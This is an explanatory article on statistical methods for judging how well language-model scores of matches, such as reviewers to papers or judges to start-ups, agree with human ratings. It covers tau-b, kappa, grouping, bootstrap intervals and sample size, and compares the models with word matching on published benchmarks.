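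Values of different measures are not directly comparable. For normally distributed scores without ties, a tau of 0.20 corresponds to a rho of about 0.30, so a study that reports the larger number may have found no more agreement. Ties can narrow this gap. *Evaluating RAG-Fusion with RAGElo* (Rackauckas, Câmara and Zavrel, 2024) compared a model's ratings of answers about electronic components with those of company experts and found a tau-b of 0.56 and a rho of 0.59. The model's ratings were on average only 0.12 points higher than the experts', but for single answers the differences mostly ranged from 1.17 points lower to 1.41 higher. The rank correlations and the small average error would not have shown that single ratings were this unreliable.

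### A test that used both correlation and kappa

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to check kappa as well. In the study, 54 models marked 1,994 answers by comparing each with a reference answer. Three experts had marked the same answers as wrong, partly right or right. Thirty-six models met the first requirement, a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average mark.

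For the second requirement, the researchers calculated each model's kappa with every expert separately and averaged the results. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.801. A model reached the top tier if its average kappa was no more than one standard deviation below the experts', and 27 of the 36 models did. GPT-4o was one of the nine that did not, with a correlation of 0.818 and a kappa of 0.728.

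Han and colleagues conclude that correlation alone is not enough. They illustrate this with an imaginary model that scores everything 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. Among the real models they tested, however, all 27 in the top tier had correlations of at least 0.826, and none of the other 27 exceeded 0.823. A correlation threshold of 0.825 would have selected the same models, so the drop from 36 to 27 is due more to where the thresholds were set than to errors that only kappa can detect.

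One likely reason is that a model has little room to be consistently harsh when it has a reference answer and only three marks to choose from. It has more room when it scores matches from 1 to 5 with no reference answer. Even in this study, the two measures diverged among weaker models. Two small models had almost identical correlations, 0.670 and 0.671, but kappas of 0.532 and 0.615.

Kappa is unnecessary if an organiser only needs the order of the matches. But a fixed cutoff, such as assigning nobody with a score below 3, also requires the model's scores to agree in value with the human ratings. The organiser can check this with kappa or by counting how often the model's score and the human rating fall on different sides of the cutoff.

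### Which comparisons should count

The calculations so far put every match into one list. With several raters, that list includes comparisons between different people's ratings, which depend on how generously each person rates. Suppose two competition judges each rate how well three start-ups suit them. The first judge is a cautious expert with a long, impressive profile, and the second is confident and has a short profile.

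| | Own ratings | Model scores | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| First competition judge | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 |
| Second competition judge | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 | −0.07 |

The model's order matches each judge's ratings exactly. The combined list has 15 comparisons. The six between ratings from the same judge are all concordant. Of the nine between the two judges, seven are discordant, one is tied in the human ratings and one is tied in the model's scores. Tau-b is (6 − 7)/√(14 × 14) = −0.07, and a researcher who saw only this figure would report that the model had failed.

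That would be unfair if the first judge is merely modest, because the seven discordant comparisons would then reflect self-image and be weak evidence about the model. If one well-informed member of staff had given all six ratings, the same comparisons would be real errors, because the model would be overrating the judge with the impressive profile.

Pooling can also make a model look better than it is, as it did with Chen and colleagues' reading-test questions. Rackauckas and colleagues also pooled their ratings of several qualities and two answering systems into one list, so part of their 0.56 may come from one quality or system generally scoring higher than another.

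*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes "sentinel" programs that score translations using only part of the information they would need, for example the original text without the translation. A program given only the original text scores every translation of a passage the same, so it can't help anyone choose between them. If its scores still correlate respectably with human ratings over a pooled list, the correlation must come from differences between passages. An organiser could run a similar test by asking the model to score each match from the competition judge's profile alone. If the pooled tau-b hardly drops without the start-up's description, the model is probably rating judges rather than matches.

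Deutsch and colleagues distinguish three ways to group translation scores, and the same three work for match scores. A researcher can pool all the scores, compare the competition judges for one start-up, or compare the start-ups for one judge. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) combines four groupings with Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations to get twelve measures. If a report gives "the Kendall correlation" without the grouping, readers can't tell which comparisons it includes.

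Matches should be grouped according to the decision the scores will inform. An organiser filling a panel chooses between judges for the same venture, and few comparisons in a pooled list are of that kind. If the 105 ground-truth matches at Harvard had consisted of three judges for each of 35 ventures, only 105 of the 5,460 comparisons, about 2%, would have been between judges for the same venture. Xi and colleagues give a single tau-b per prompt and mention no grouping for GPT-4o. They did group by venture when comparing their software's matches with the staff's. They compared each software match with each manual match for the same venture, counted equal ratings as half a win, and combined the results across ventures.

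When tau-b is computed within groups, it is often undefined for small ones because all the scores in a group are equal. With three judges per start-up, for example, a model will quite often give all three a 4. Researchers usually drop such groups and average the rest, which can favor a model that gives equal scores in difficult groups. In the translation data, the program MaTESe had a tau-b of 0.281 and another program, Metric-X, had 0.270, but MaTESe's average covered only 773 passages, compared with 1,133 for Metric-X. On those 773 passages, Metric-X scored higher than MaTESe, at 0.296.

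A simple remedy is to count C, D and the ties within each group, add up the counts over all groups, and then apply the tau-b formula once. A start-up whose judges all get a 4 then stays in the test and lowers the result through its ties. Larger groups also carry more weight, which is reasonable because tau-b for a group of two judges can only be 1, −1 or undefined.

### The within-person loss

Stelmakh and colleagues solve both problems with a measure designed for reviewers' ratings of their own expertise. It compares two papers only if the same person rated both. For each comparison, the gap is the difference between the person's two ratings. A program that puts the papers in the wrong order pays the full gap, and one that gives them equal scores pays half of it. The correct order costs nothing. The loss adds up these charges over all reviewers and divides by the largest possible total:

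Loss = (gaps in the wrong order + ½ × gaps tied by the program) / (all gaps)

The loss is 0 for a perfect order and 1 for a completely reversed one. A tie counts as half an error because an organiser who picks one of two tied papers at random will be wrong half the time. A program that gives every paper the same score therefore has a loss of 0.50, whereas tau-b would be undefined. Papers that the reviewer rated equally have a gap of zero, so the order the program puts them in doesn't affect the loss.

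If one person had given all eight human scores in the worked example, the gaps between scores in the 28 comparisons would add up to 50. The two discordant comparisons have gaps of 2 and 1, which add 3 to the total loss. The nine comparisons that the model tied have gaps totalling 16, but ties count half, so they add 8. Dividing by the sum of all the gaps gives a loss of 11/50 = 0.22. Without the weighting by gap, the loss would be (2 + 4.5)/25 = 0.26, which is half of 1 − 0.48, where 0.48 is the first of the two fractions behind tau-b, based on the 25 comparisons where the human scores differ.

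In the example of the two competition judges, the loss is 0 because the model orders each judge's start-ups correctly. Scoring the order within each judge's list removes the effect of modesty, but it also hides any systematic bias the model has towards people with long profiles. The loss therefore can't show whether a program finds the right reviewer for a given paper.

The five programs that Stelmakh and colleagues tested on titles and abstracts, none of them an LLM judge, had losses between 0.24 and 0.34. The best was Specter+MFR, which uses embeddings and had a loss of 0.24, compared with 0.28 for a version of the word-matching Toronto system. Because large gaps dominate the loss, the researchers also looked separately at easy and hard comparisons. When a reviewer had rated one paper at least 4 and the other at most 2, Specter+MFR chose correctly 88% of the time and the word-matching program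 80%. When the reviewer had rated both papers at least 4 but not equally, the figures were 60% and 62%, only a little better than guessing. An organiser who mainly wants to avoid bad matches would have some reason to prefer Specter+MFR, but neither program was clearly better at choosing between two good matches.

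## What the p-value says, and how many matches are needed

Chance alone can move a correlation away from zero, especially when there are few matches. A p-value depends on a null hypothesis. For the Harvard test, Xi and colleagues state the null hypothesis that GPT-4o's scores and the ground-truth ratings are independent, so knowing one does not help you predict the other.

### Two ways to compute it

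The most direct way to estimate the p-value is to randomly shuffle the model's scores among the matches many times and count how often tau-b comes out at least as far from zero as the real value. This works because, if the two sets of scores are independent, each of the model's scores could equally well have gone to any other match. Shuffling doesn't change how many matches have each score, so the number of ties on each side stays the same and only C − D, the difference between the numbers of concordant and discordant comparisons, varies.

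The worked example has only eight matches, so it is possible to check every arrangement of the model's scores. The model gave three 3s, four 4s and one 5, which can be distributed over eight matches in 280 ways. The real arrangement had a C − D of 12 and a tau-b of 0.55. C − D is 12 or more in 18 of the 280 arrangements and −12 or less in 15, so the p-value is 33/280, or 0.118. With these scores, chance alone would give a tau-b at least that far from zero about 12% of the time.

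With 105 matches there are too many arrangements to list, so a program draws a few thousand at random. If k of N shuffles give a result at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is (1 + k)/(1 + N). Adding 1 to both k and N counts the real arrangement as one of the possibilities, which prevents a p-value of exactly zero. Xi and colleagues used this formula with 5,000 shuffles when they compared their software's matches with the staff's.

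The second method replaces the shuffles with a normal distribution. Under independence C − D has a mean of zero, and without ties its variance is n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/18. Ties change the variance to

Var(C − D) = [n(n − 1)(2n + 5) − Σt(t − 1)(2t + 5) − Σu(u − 1)(2u + 5)] / 18
 + [Σt(t − 1) × Σu(u − 1)] / [2n(n − 1)]
 + [Σt(t − 1)(t − 2) × Σu(u − 1)(u − 2)] / [9n(n − 1)(n − 2)]

where t runs over the sizes of the groups of equal human ratings and u over the sizes of the groups of equal model scores. For the eight matches, the first line is (1,176 − 54 − 222)/18 = 50, the second adds 0.96 and the third adds nothing. The standard deviation is the square root of 50.96, or 7.14. The observed 12 is 1.68 standard deviations from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.093. The approximation is somewhat too optimistic here because eight matches are too few for it.

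SciPy's `kendalltau` function uses the approximation whenever scores tie, and gives an error if the user requests the exact calculation. SciPy's tutorial *Kendall's tau test* shows that the approximation and shuffling give markedly different p-values for seven liver samples with ties, and recommends shuffling for small samples with ties. For 105 matches, the two methods usually agree closely.

Other programs can give different p-values for the same data. *Kendall rank correlation*, the manual page for a package in the statistics language R, says that R's built-in test is less accurate than the package when there are ties. A reader commenting on Real Statistics' *Basic Concepts* reports p-values of 0.002 from SPSS and 0.0136 from another formula, and attributes the difference to the standard error. Anyone who publishes a p-value for tied scores should therefore name the software.

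### What high and low p-values mean

The zero-shot prompt at Harvard had a p-value of 0.822. If GPT-4o's scores were unrelated to the human ratings, 82% of samples would give a tau-b at least as far from zero as the observed −0.02. This doesn't mean there is an 82% chance that the scores and ratings are unrelated, because many weak but real correlations would often produce an equally unremarkable result. As SciPy's tutorial explains, the test can provide evidence against independence but not for it.

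A low p-value is just as easy to misread, because it depends on the number of matches as well as the strength of the correlation. Suppose an organiser tests a model on 2,000 matches, the model and the human raters both spread their scores evenly from 1 to 5, and tau-b is 0.04. The p-value is about 0.025, which most researchers would call significant. But the organiser wouldn't notice any benefit from using the model, because among pairs of matches that neither the model nor the raters tie, the model agrees with the raters' order only about 52.5% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss.

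To argue that a correlation is too weak to matter, researchers need an interval, a range of values for the true correlation that are reasonably compatible with the data. They first decide on the smallest correlation that would be useful. If the whole interval lies below that value, they have evidence that the model isn't useful. If the interval includes both zero and useful values, the test was too small to settle the question.

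### The Harvard results again

Xi and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but rough ones can be estimated from their published figures and the number of matches. These estimates assume that the test used all 105 matches and that the matches were independent.

Under the null hypothesis and without ties, the standard error of tau-b is

√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

which is 0.066 for 105 matches. With ties, it is the square root of the variance above, divided by the denominator of tau-b. If the humans and GPT-4o both used the five scores equally often, it is 0.078. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side, and the table uses the larger value.

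| Setting | Tau-b | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | −0.02 | −0.17 to 0.13 |
| One-shot | 0.00 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Few-shot | 0.02 | −0.13 to 0.17 |

A moderate correlation with the ground-truth ratings is therefore unlikely. The 0.251 that Gemma 3 reached on the fluency of summaries, for example, lies well outside all three intervals. But a tau-b of 0.1 lies inside all three. Even at 0.17, GPT-4o would put only about six in ten comparisons in the human order, not counting ties. The results are good evidence that GPT-4o was not a reliable matchmaker with these prompts, and weak evidence that its scores contained no information at all. (Because of errors in the ratings, its correlation with true match quality could be somewhat higher.)

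The three tests used the same model and the same 105 human ratings, so together they provide less than three times the evidence of one test. If those ratings happened to be unusually hard to predict, all three correlations were lower as a result.

The published p-values provide a check on the assumed number of matches. A p-value of 0.752 puts the few-shot result 0.316 standard errors from zero. Since its tau-b rounds to 0.02, it is at most 0.025, so the standard error can't be much above 0.079. The same reasoning for the zero-shot result gives a standard error of at least 0.067. A test with 105 matches fits both limits, although a somewhat smaller or larger one would too.

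The paper doesn't report the distribution of GPT-4o's scores, but we can infer something about it from the few-shot limit. If the model had used only two different scores on 105 matches, the standard error would have been at least 0.080. GPT-4o therefore probably used three or more different scores in that setting, provided the researchers used the standard approximation.

A proper interval requires the scores themselves. The standard errors above describe how tau-b scatters when the true correlation is zero, and the scatter differs somewhat when it isn't. The usual solution is the bootstrap:

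1. Draw 105 matches at random from the 105 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Calculate tau-b for the drawn matches.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Sort the results and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The values that remain span the 95% interval.

The bootstrap keeps each drawn match's human rating and model score together because it simulates repeating the study with new matches. Shuffling separates them to simulate having no relationship between ratings and scores. Only the Harvard team can run the bootstrap for GPT-4o, because data privacy agreements prevent the team from releasing the data.

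### How many matches a test needs

A test's power is its chance of producing a p-value below 0.05 when the true correlation has a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which requires a true correlation about 2.8 standard errors from zero. That is the 1.96 needed for significance plus another 0.84 so that the estimate passes that threshold 80% of the time. With a standard error of 0.078, the Harvard test had 80% power for a true tau-b of about 0.22.

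The same rule gives the number of matches needed for other correlations, rounded here to the nearest ten:

| True tau-b | Matches needed, no ties | Matches needed, five scores used equally often | Power with 105 matches and five scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 350 | 500 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 90 | 130 | 72% |
| 0.3 | 40 | 60 | 97% |

Detecting a correlation half as large takes four times as many matches, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. With five equally common scores, the standard error is roughly 0.8/√n. The column without ties shows how many fewer matches could be needed with finer scores, but using a probability-weighted average from the model removes ties only from the model's scores, not from the human ratings.

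Detecting a correlation takes fewer matches than estimating it precisely. An organiser needs about 250 matches to estimate tau-b to within 0.1 either side, and nearly 1,000 to estimate it to within 0.05. A pilot with 60 matches can show that a model with a tau-b of 0.3 is better than chance, but the confidence interval will run from about 0.1 to 0.5.

More data reduces chance error but not a model's consistent mistakes. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five recent models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They then tested how many verdicts were needed to identify which of two chatbots the users preferred. With Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge, 25 verdicts were enough for 22 of 23 pairs of chatbots. With GPT-6 Luna, even up to 100 verdicts per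 pair were not enough for 16 of the 23.

Han and Kim's study also shows why the number of items ranked matters. They calculated tau between two rankings of chatbots, one from users' votes and one from a model's verdicts. There were 4,000 votes but only nine chatbots, which makes 36 pairs to compare. If the rankings disagree on four more pairs, tau falls from 0.89 to 0.67. They found that nine chatbots were too few to tell from tau alone whether a model's disagreements with users were systematic or random.

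### Matches that share a person or a start-up

The formulas assume that each match provides separate evidence, but often several matches involve the same competition judge or start-up. If a model overrates one investor with a famous employer, it probably does so in all seven of that investor's matches, so those seven errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. In an extreme case, copying every row of a spreadsheet would leave tau-b unchanged and shrink its standard error by about 30%, although it would add no new ratings.

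Several ratings of the same object cause the same problem. For example, Rackauckas and colleagues report a tau-b of 0.56 from a pooled list covering four qualities and two answering systems, so a single question could contribute up to eight ratings. They calculated their p-value, which is below 0.01, as if all those ratings were independent. A correlation this strong would be significant with only 20 independent ratings, so it is probably real, but its strength is much less certain than it would be if every rating in the list were independent. The mistake is easy to make because SciPy's function flattens a table with several columns into one list by default.

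The bootstrap can handle dependence if it draws whole groups. When matches share competition judges, the program draws judges at random with replacement and takes all of each judge's matches. One judge's unusual scores then enter or leave the sample together, as they would in a new study with different people. This usually makes the interval wider. The interval is unreliable with very few groups. If the data contain only five judges, resampling cannot show how much judges vary, however many samples the program draws.

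Matches at a competition can share a judge or a start-up, since each start-up has several judges and each judge has several start-ups. A cautious solution is to draw judges and start-ups separately, with replacement, and weight each match by the number of times its judge was drawn multiplied by the number of times its start-up was drawn. A match whose judge was drawn twice and whose start-up was drawn three times would count six times. This method tends to make the interval too wide rather than too narrow.

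The program also has to shuffle scores within groups. If an organiser wants to know whether the model can choose among judges for a given start-up, the program should shuffle scores only among that start-up's judges. Xi and colleagues did something similar when they compared software with staff. They exchanged the labels "software" and "staff" only among matches for the same venture, and did not relabel matches that both methods had chosen. If many of the 105 matches in the GPT-4o test shared a judge or a venture, the intervals given for the three prompts are too narrow.

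### Comparing prompts on the same matches

Comparing the p-values for two versions of a prompt doesn't show whether adding examples improved it. One version might have a p-value of 0.04 and the other 0.06 although their correlations are almost the same. A test for improvement compares the difference between the two values of tau-b with the standard error of that difference.

Because both prompts scored the same matches, much of the luck in the sample affects both correlations. Many obvious matches, for example, would raise both. A paired bootstrap accounts for this by drawing one set of matches, calculating tau-b for both prompts on that set and recording the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form an interval. If the interval excludes zero, the improvement is unlikely to be luck.

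Han and Kim resampled jointly in this way. Each of their 1,000 bootstrap samples used the same chatbot answers for the human votes and all five models, so a lucky draw affected every model at once.

At Harvard, the correlation was 0.04 higher with the few-shot prompt than with the zero-shot prompt. If the errors in the two correlations were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be 0.078 × √2, or 0.11. If the errors were strongly related, with a correlation of 0.8, it would still be 0.05. The difference would be significant only if the errors had a correlation of about 0.97, which would require the two prompts to rank the matches almost identically. So the examples had no demonstrable effect, though an improvement of 0.1 could have gone unnoticed.

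Testing several prompts also raises the chance of a false alarm. With three independent tests of a useless model, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Holm's method keeps that chance at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent. It compares the smallest of the three p-values with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The smallest p-value at Harvard was 0.752, so no correction could have changed the conclusion. Holm's method matters when one of several prompts appears to work, but it corrects only the p-value and does not remove the upward bias in the best prompt's tau-b.

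### Stricter tests than "better than zero"

A model can be significantly better than chance and still be much worse than the people it would replace. Researchers can apply a stricter test by setting a higher threshold before they see the results. Han and Kim preregistered the hypothesis that the models' median tau with the users' ranking would exceed 0.8. All five values were positive, but their median was 0.67 (range 0.17 to 0.89), so the results did not support the hypothesis.

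A threshold such as 0.8 is somewhat arbitrary, because people don't agree perfectly with each other either. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* replaces it with a direct comparison between the model and each human rater. The test needs at least three people who have rated many of the same items, and it usually needs 50 to 100 items.

The method sets aside one rater at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model's rating or that rater's is closer to the remaining ratings. Suppose three staff members rate a match 2, 3 and 4, and the model rates it 4. With the first rater set aside, the remaining ratings are 3 and 4. The model's 4 is closer to them than the first rater's 2, so the model wins that item. If the model and the rater are equally close, both get credit.

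For each rater, the test then calculates how often the model did at least as well as the rater and how often the rater did at least as well as the model. Because the model's ratings cost less, its rate may fall below the rater's by a margin, for which the paper recommends 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A t-test, corrected for multiple testing, checks whether the model's rate is significantly above the rater's rate minus the margin. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the raters.

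The margin strongly affects the outcome. With margins above 0.3, four leading models of the time passed on nearly all ten datasets, and with margins below 0.05 they failed on nearly all ten. Researchers therefore have to choose and justify the margin before running the test.

Passing also doesn't guarantee that a model can rank. On a set of news summaries, the small model Mistral had the best average result of six models, doing at least as well as a human rater 62% of the time, but its Pearson correlation with the human ratings was only 0.12, the lowest of the six. This happened because 89% of the human ratings for consistency were 5s, and Mistral also gave mostly 5s, while the other models gave a 5 about 30% of the time. A model that rates almost every match a 4 could pass in the same way if most human ratings were 4s, so an organiser should also look at tau-b.

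The original test requires the same people to rate all the items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It needs at least three human ratings per item, but different people can rate different items. The test draws a bootstrap sample of items and measures how well the human ratings agree. Then it replaces one human rating per item with the model's and measures agreement again. If agreement hardly falls, the model's ratings preserve what the human ratings have in common.

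By default, disagreement may grow by at most 10%. If human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so agreement may fall to 0.56. The allowance shrinks for larger panels, where replacing one rating has less effect. The model passes if its loss stays within the limit in at least 95% of the bootstrap samples. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets, and 71 of 201 combinations (35%) passed. When they gave each model the best of five prompting techniques for each dataset, 47% passed, but that figure is somewhat too high because they chose the best technique after seeing the results. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

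The test requires three ratings per match, which is demanding for match scoring and rules out self-ratings. Omar and colleagues recommend it only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that the raters share too little judgment to preserve. The test also measures whether ratings agree in value, not only in order.

An organiser who only needs the matches ranked can compare correlations instead. If two people have rated every match, the organiser can draw bootstrap samples of the matches and, for each sample, calculate the tau-b between the two people and the model's average tau-b with each of them. The interval for the difference shows how far the model falls short of a second human. Comparing the model with each person separately is fairer, because averaged ratings contain less error and would favour the model. A model that equals the second human may still be well below the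 highest tau-b that the ratings' reliability allows.

### Choosing which matches people rate

The number of ratings limits all of these tests, so it helps to choose the matches well. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses other language models as stand-ins for the human raters when choosing the matches.

The organiser first has the tested model and several other models score every match, which costs little. The program calculates the average correlation between the tested model and the others over all matches, then repeats the calculation on, say, 20 random subsets of the size the organiser can afford to have rated. People rate only the subset whose correlation is closest to that of the full set. The idea is that if a subset is typical of how the models agree with each other, it is probably also typical of how the tested model agrees with people.

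Unell and colleagues tested this on 15 datasets with four measures of agreement, including Kendall's tau. The estimate's average error was 18.7% lower than with a random subset, and the method needed 32.5% fewer human ratings for the same accuracy. If the same held for match scoring, about 70 ratings would be as accurate as 105 randomly chosen ones. For one medical dataset, where experts are expensive, they estimate a saving of up to $1,041.67.

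The method beat random selection in 84% of comparisons on the size of the error, but in only 65% on whether a model's agreement exceeds a set threshold, which is the decision an organiser faces. The method could also give misleading results if the other models share the tested model's mistakes, since the subset would then be typical of the models and not of people.

Metric Match is designed to produce a single accurate estimate and doesn't provide an interval. The formulas and the simple bootstrap above assume randomly chosen matches, so they may not apply to a subset chosen by Metric Match. An organiser who needs a p-value or an interval should have people rate a random sample. An organiser who is only screening several models or prompts could use Metric Match to save ratings for the final test.

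## How models have scored matches in other settings

GPT-4o's scores at Harvard had no detectable relationship with the human ratings. In most other published tests of match scoring, language models did clearly better than chance, though often no better than much simpler software. The tests use different measures, so an accuracy of 77% in one can't be compared directly with a correlation of 0.57 in another. It is more useful to compare each model's result with the result expected from random scores and the result a simpler program achieved on the same test.

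### Word matching as a rival

The simpler program is usually TF-IDF, the word-matching technique that also supplied one component of the Harvard ensemble. Amado Olivo and colleagues, who used it to match astronomers with telescope proposals, describe a typical version. The program joins a reviewer's abstracts into one document and counts how often each word and two-word phrase occurs. It multiplies each count by the weight

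log((1 + N) / (1 + n)) + 1

where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 documents, a word found in 500 of them has a weight of 1.7, and a word found in only four has a weight of 6.3.

Each document is now a list of weighted counts. To score a match, the program multiplies the reviewer's and the proposal's values for each word, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists, so a long publication record does not automatically raise the score. Because both values include the word's weight, a shared rare word adds about 14 times as much to the sum as a shared common one, and a phrase like "brown dwarf" can decide a match almost by itself.

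The method can't detect that "cardiac" and "heart" are related. But it takes almost no compute, always gives the same score for the same texts, and rarely produces a tie.

### Reviewers and papers

Liu and colleagues compared word matching against two language models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, on the self-ratings in LR-Bench and those Stelmakh and colleagues had collected. The prompt gave the paper's title and abstract, the reviewer's recent publications and a description of each rating from 1 to 5, in wording close to what the human raters had seen. It contained no rated examples. The model had to end its answer with a whole number.

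The researchers report precision, the share of comparisons in the right order, and loss, which weights each comparison by the gap between the two human ratings. Random scores would give about 50% precision and 0.50 loss.

| Method | Right order: two reviewers, one paper | Right order: two papers, one reviewer | "Precision" on the Stelmakh data | Loss: two reviewers | Loss: two papers | Loss on the Stelmakh data |
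|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 70.3% | 72.3% | 71.9% | 0.265 | 0.233 | 0.281 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% | 53.9% | 77.4% | 0.278 | 0.235 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3-Max | 47.2% | 55.3% | 77.5% | 0.271 | 0.229 | 0.225 |
| SPECTER2 (embeddings) | 74.1% | 72.9% | 78.6% | 0.190 | 0.218 | 0.214 |
| RATE (embeddings trained for this task) | 76.9% | 75.3% | 80.1% | 0.180 | 0.193 | 0.199 |

On LR-Bench, the language models did no better than chance at putting pairs in the right order, far behind word matching, but their loss was about the same as word matching's. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models get the easy comparisons right and the hard ones wrong. That would produce this pattern, because a mistake between a 4 and a 5 adds little to the loss but counts as a full error when measuring the share of pairs in the right order.

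Ties are another possible explanation. A model that can only give whole-number scores from 1 to 5 will often give two reviewers the same score, whereas word matching and embeddings produce decimals. A tie counts as a failure when calculating the share in the right order, but adds nothing to the loss under the formula printed in the paper.

The published figures can be used to test this. The percentages for two reviewers are consistent with a total of 212 comparisons, and the losses with a total gap of 376 rating points. DeepSeek failed on 106 of the 212. If it had put all 106 in the wrong order, each would have added at least one rating point, and the loss would have been at least 106/376, or 0.282, but the reported loss is 0.278. For Qwen3-Max, which failed on 112, the minimum would have been 0.298, but the reported loss is 0.271. Some of the failures must therefore have been ties, so hard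 comparisons alone can't account for the contradiction.

The printed formula doesn't quite fit the published losses either. Human ratings in LR-Bench are whole numbers, so if ties added nothing to the loss, every loss would be a whole number divided by 376. Many of the published losses have a half in the numerator, such as 104.5/376 for DeepSeek. The researchers apparently added half the gap between the human ratings for each tie, as Stelmakh and colleagues did in the original version of the measure.

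The human ratings differed by about 1.6 points on average when word matching failed and 1.4 points when RATE failed. If the differences were similar when the language models failed, a rough estimate is that the models tied the two reviewers in about 30% to 45% of comparisons and were right in roughly 70% to 85% of the rest. Liu and colleagues may still be partly right, because ties probably occurred most often between reviewers with similar expertise. But a tie is less harmful than picking the wrong reviewer, and a finer scale or a probability-weighted average might break many of the ties.

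The apparent jump from about 50% on LR-Bench to 77% on the Stelmakh data comes mostly from a difference in how the results were calculated. For nearly every method, the "precision" on the Stelmakh data is exactly 1 minus the loss, so it weights comparisons by their gap and gives half credit for ties. Calculated the same way, the two models' results on LR-Bench would be 72% to 77%, not much lower than on the Stelmakh data.

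The loss is the fairer measure because it treats a tie like a random choice. By that measure, the language models did as well as word matching on LR-Bench and clearly better on the Stelmakh data. SPECTER2, an embedding model trained on citations between papers, did better than both on LR-Bench, especially at choosing between reviewers. Its figures are slightly inflated because the researchers tried several ways to combine a reviewer's papers and chose the best after seeing the results.

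### Asking about separate areas of expertise

In *MERIT*, the same four researchers asked models a different kind of question, a yes or no on whether each of 610 matches from LR-Bench was suitable. They counted a self-rating of 4 or 5 as suitable and anything lower as unsuitable. They either asked the model directly or told it to list the kinds of expertise the paper requires, then look for evidence of each in the reviewer's publications before deciding. The models could reason before answering with either prompt, so the comparison isolates the effect of the prescribed steps.

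With the direct prompt, Qwen3.5-Plus found 95.67% of the suitable reviewers, but only 50.52% of those it labeled suitable were actually suitable. The paper describes this as predicting that nearly all candidates are suitable. The percentages imply that the model labeled 481 of the 610 matches (79%) suitable, when only 254 (42%) had a self-rating of 4 or 5. Its overall accuracy was 59.2%, compared with 58.4% for labeling every match unsuitable.

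This doesn't mean the answers were worthless. For yes-or-no answers, tau-b can be calculated directly from the numbers of right and wrong answers of each kind:

| Model and prompt | Called suitable | Accuracy | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus, direct | 79% | 59.2% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, separate areas | 62% | 67.9% | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, direct | 70% | 63.1% | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, separate areas | 55% | 69.5% | 0.42 |
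| MERIT's own 4-billion-parameter model, separate areas | 55% | 71.6% | 0.46 |

Even the direct prompt gave a tau-b well above zero, although values based on only two levels on each side aren't fully comparable with tau-b on a five-point scale. Asking about separate areas improved both models' results, but part of the gain may come from a stricter cutoff for saying yes rather than from more accurate judgements of who is more suitable. The bias towards yes is understandable because software had already selected every candidate in LR-Bench for having written on a similar topic, so a model that only checks whether the topics are related will usually answer yes.

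Pan, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Paper-to-Paper*, had Qwen3 turn each paper and each reviewer's publications into three lists of tags, for topics, methods and applications. They first narrowed the pool of reviewers by combining tag matches with embeddings. The model then scored each remaining reviewer four times, as an area chair, a theorist, an application expert and a systems expert. They told it to follow a rubric, giving each of the paper's tags 1 point for a close match among the reviewer's tags, 0.5 for a related one and 0 otherwise, and then converting the totals into a rating.

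They tested the system on three older collections in which relevance is rated from 0 to 3. Each figure below averages the share of the top five reviewers who are relevant and the share who are highly relevant. For the two larger collections, the average also includes the same shares for the top ten. The figures can't reach 100 when a paper has too few relevant reviewers to fill those places.

| Method | NeurIPS (34 papers) | SIGIR (73 papers) | SciRepEval (107 papers) |
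|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 36.2 | 28.3 | 43.0 |
| Language model's rubric scores alone | 39.1 | 31.1 | 43.5 |
| First stage alone | 45.6 | 32.1 | 46.6 |
| First stage plus direct ranking by the model | 42.6 | 31.6 | 46.3 |
| First stage plus rubric scores | 46.4 | 32.4 | 46.8 |

Rubric scores beat direct ranking on all three collections. Direct ranking was worse than leaving out the model's judgment. But the rubric scores improved on the first stage's results by less than one point, and with 34 papers a difference of 0.8 could easily be chance. The SIGIR collection also favours the method, because its relevance labels were computed from the overlap between a paper's tags and a reviewer's. The language model seems to have been more useful for writing the profiles than for judging the matches, at least on SIGIR, where embeddings alone reached only 26.8.

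### Telescope proposals

The largest gap in favour of word matching comes from the European Southern Observatory. Amado Olivo and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a reviewer's recent abstracts and a proposal's abstract, and asked only for a score from 0 to 100. In the authorship test, word matching ranked the nominated reviewer among the top 25 of 379 candidates for 79.5% of the 435 proposals, compared with 51.5% for GPT-4o mini. The nominated reviewer's median rank was 4 with word matching and 24 with GPT-4o mini.

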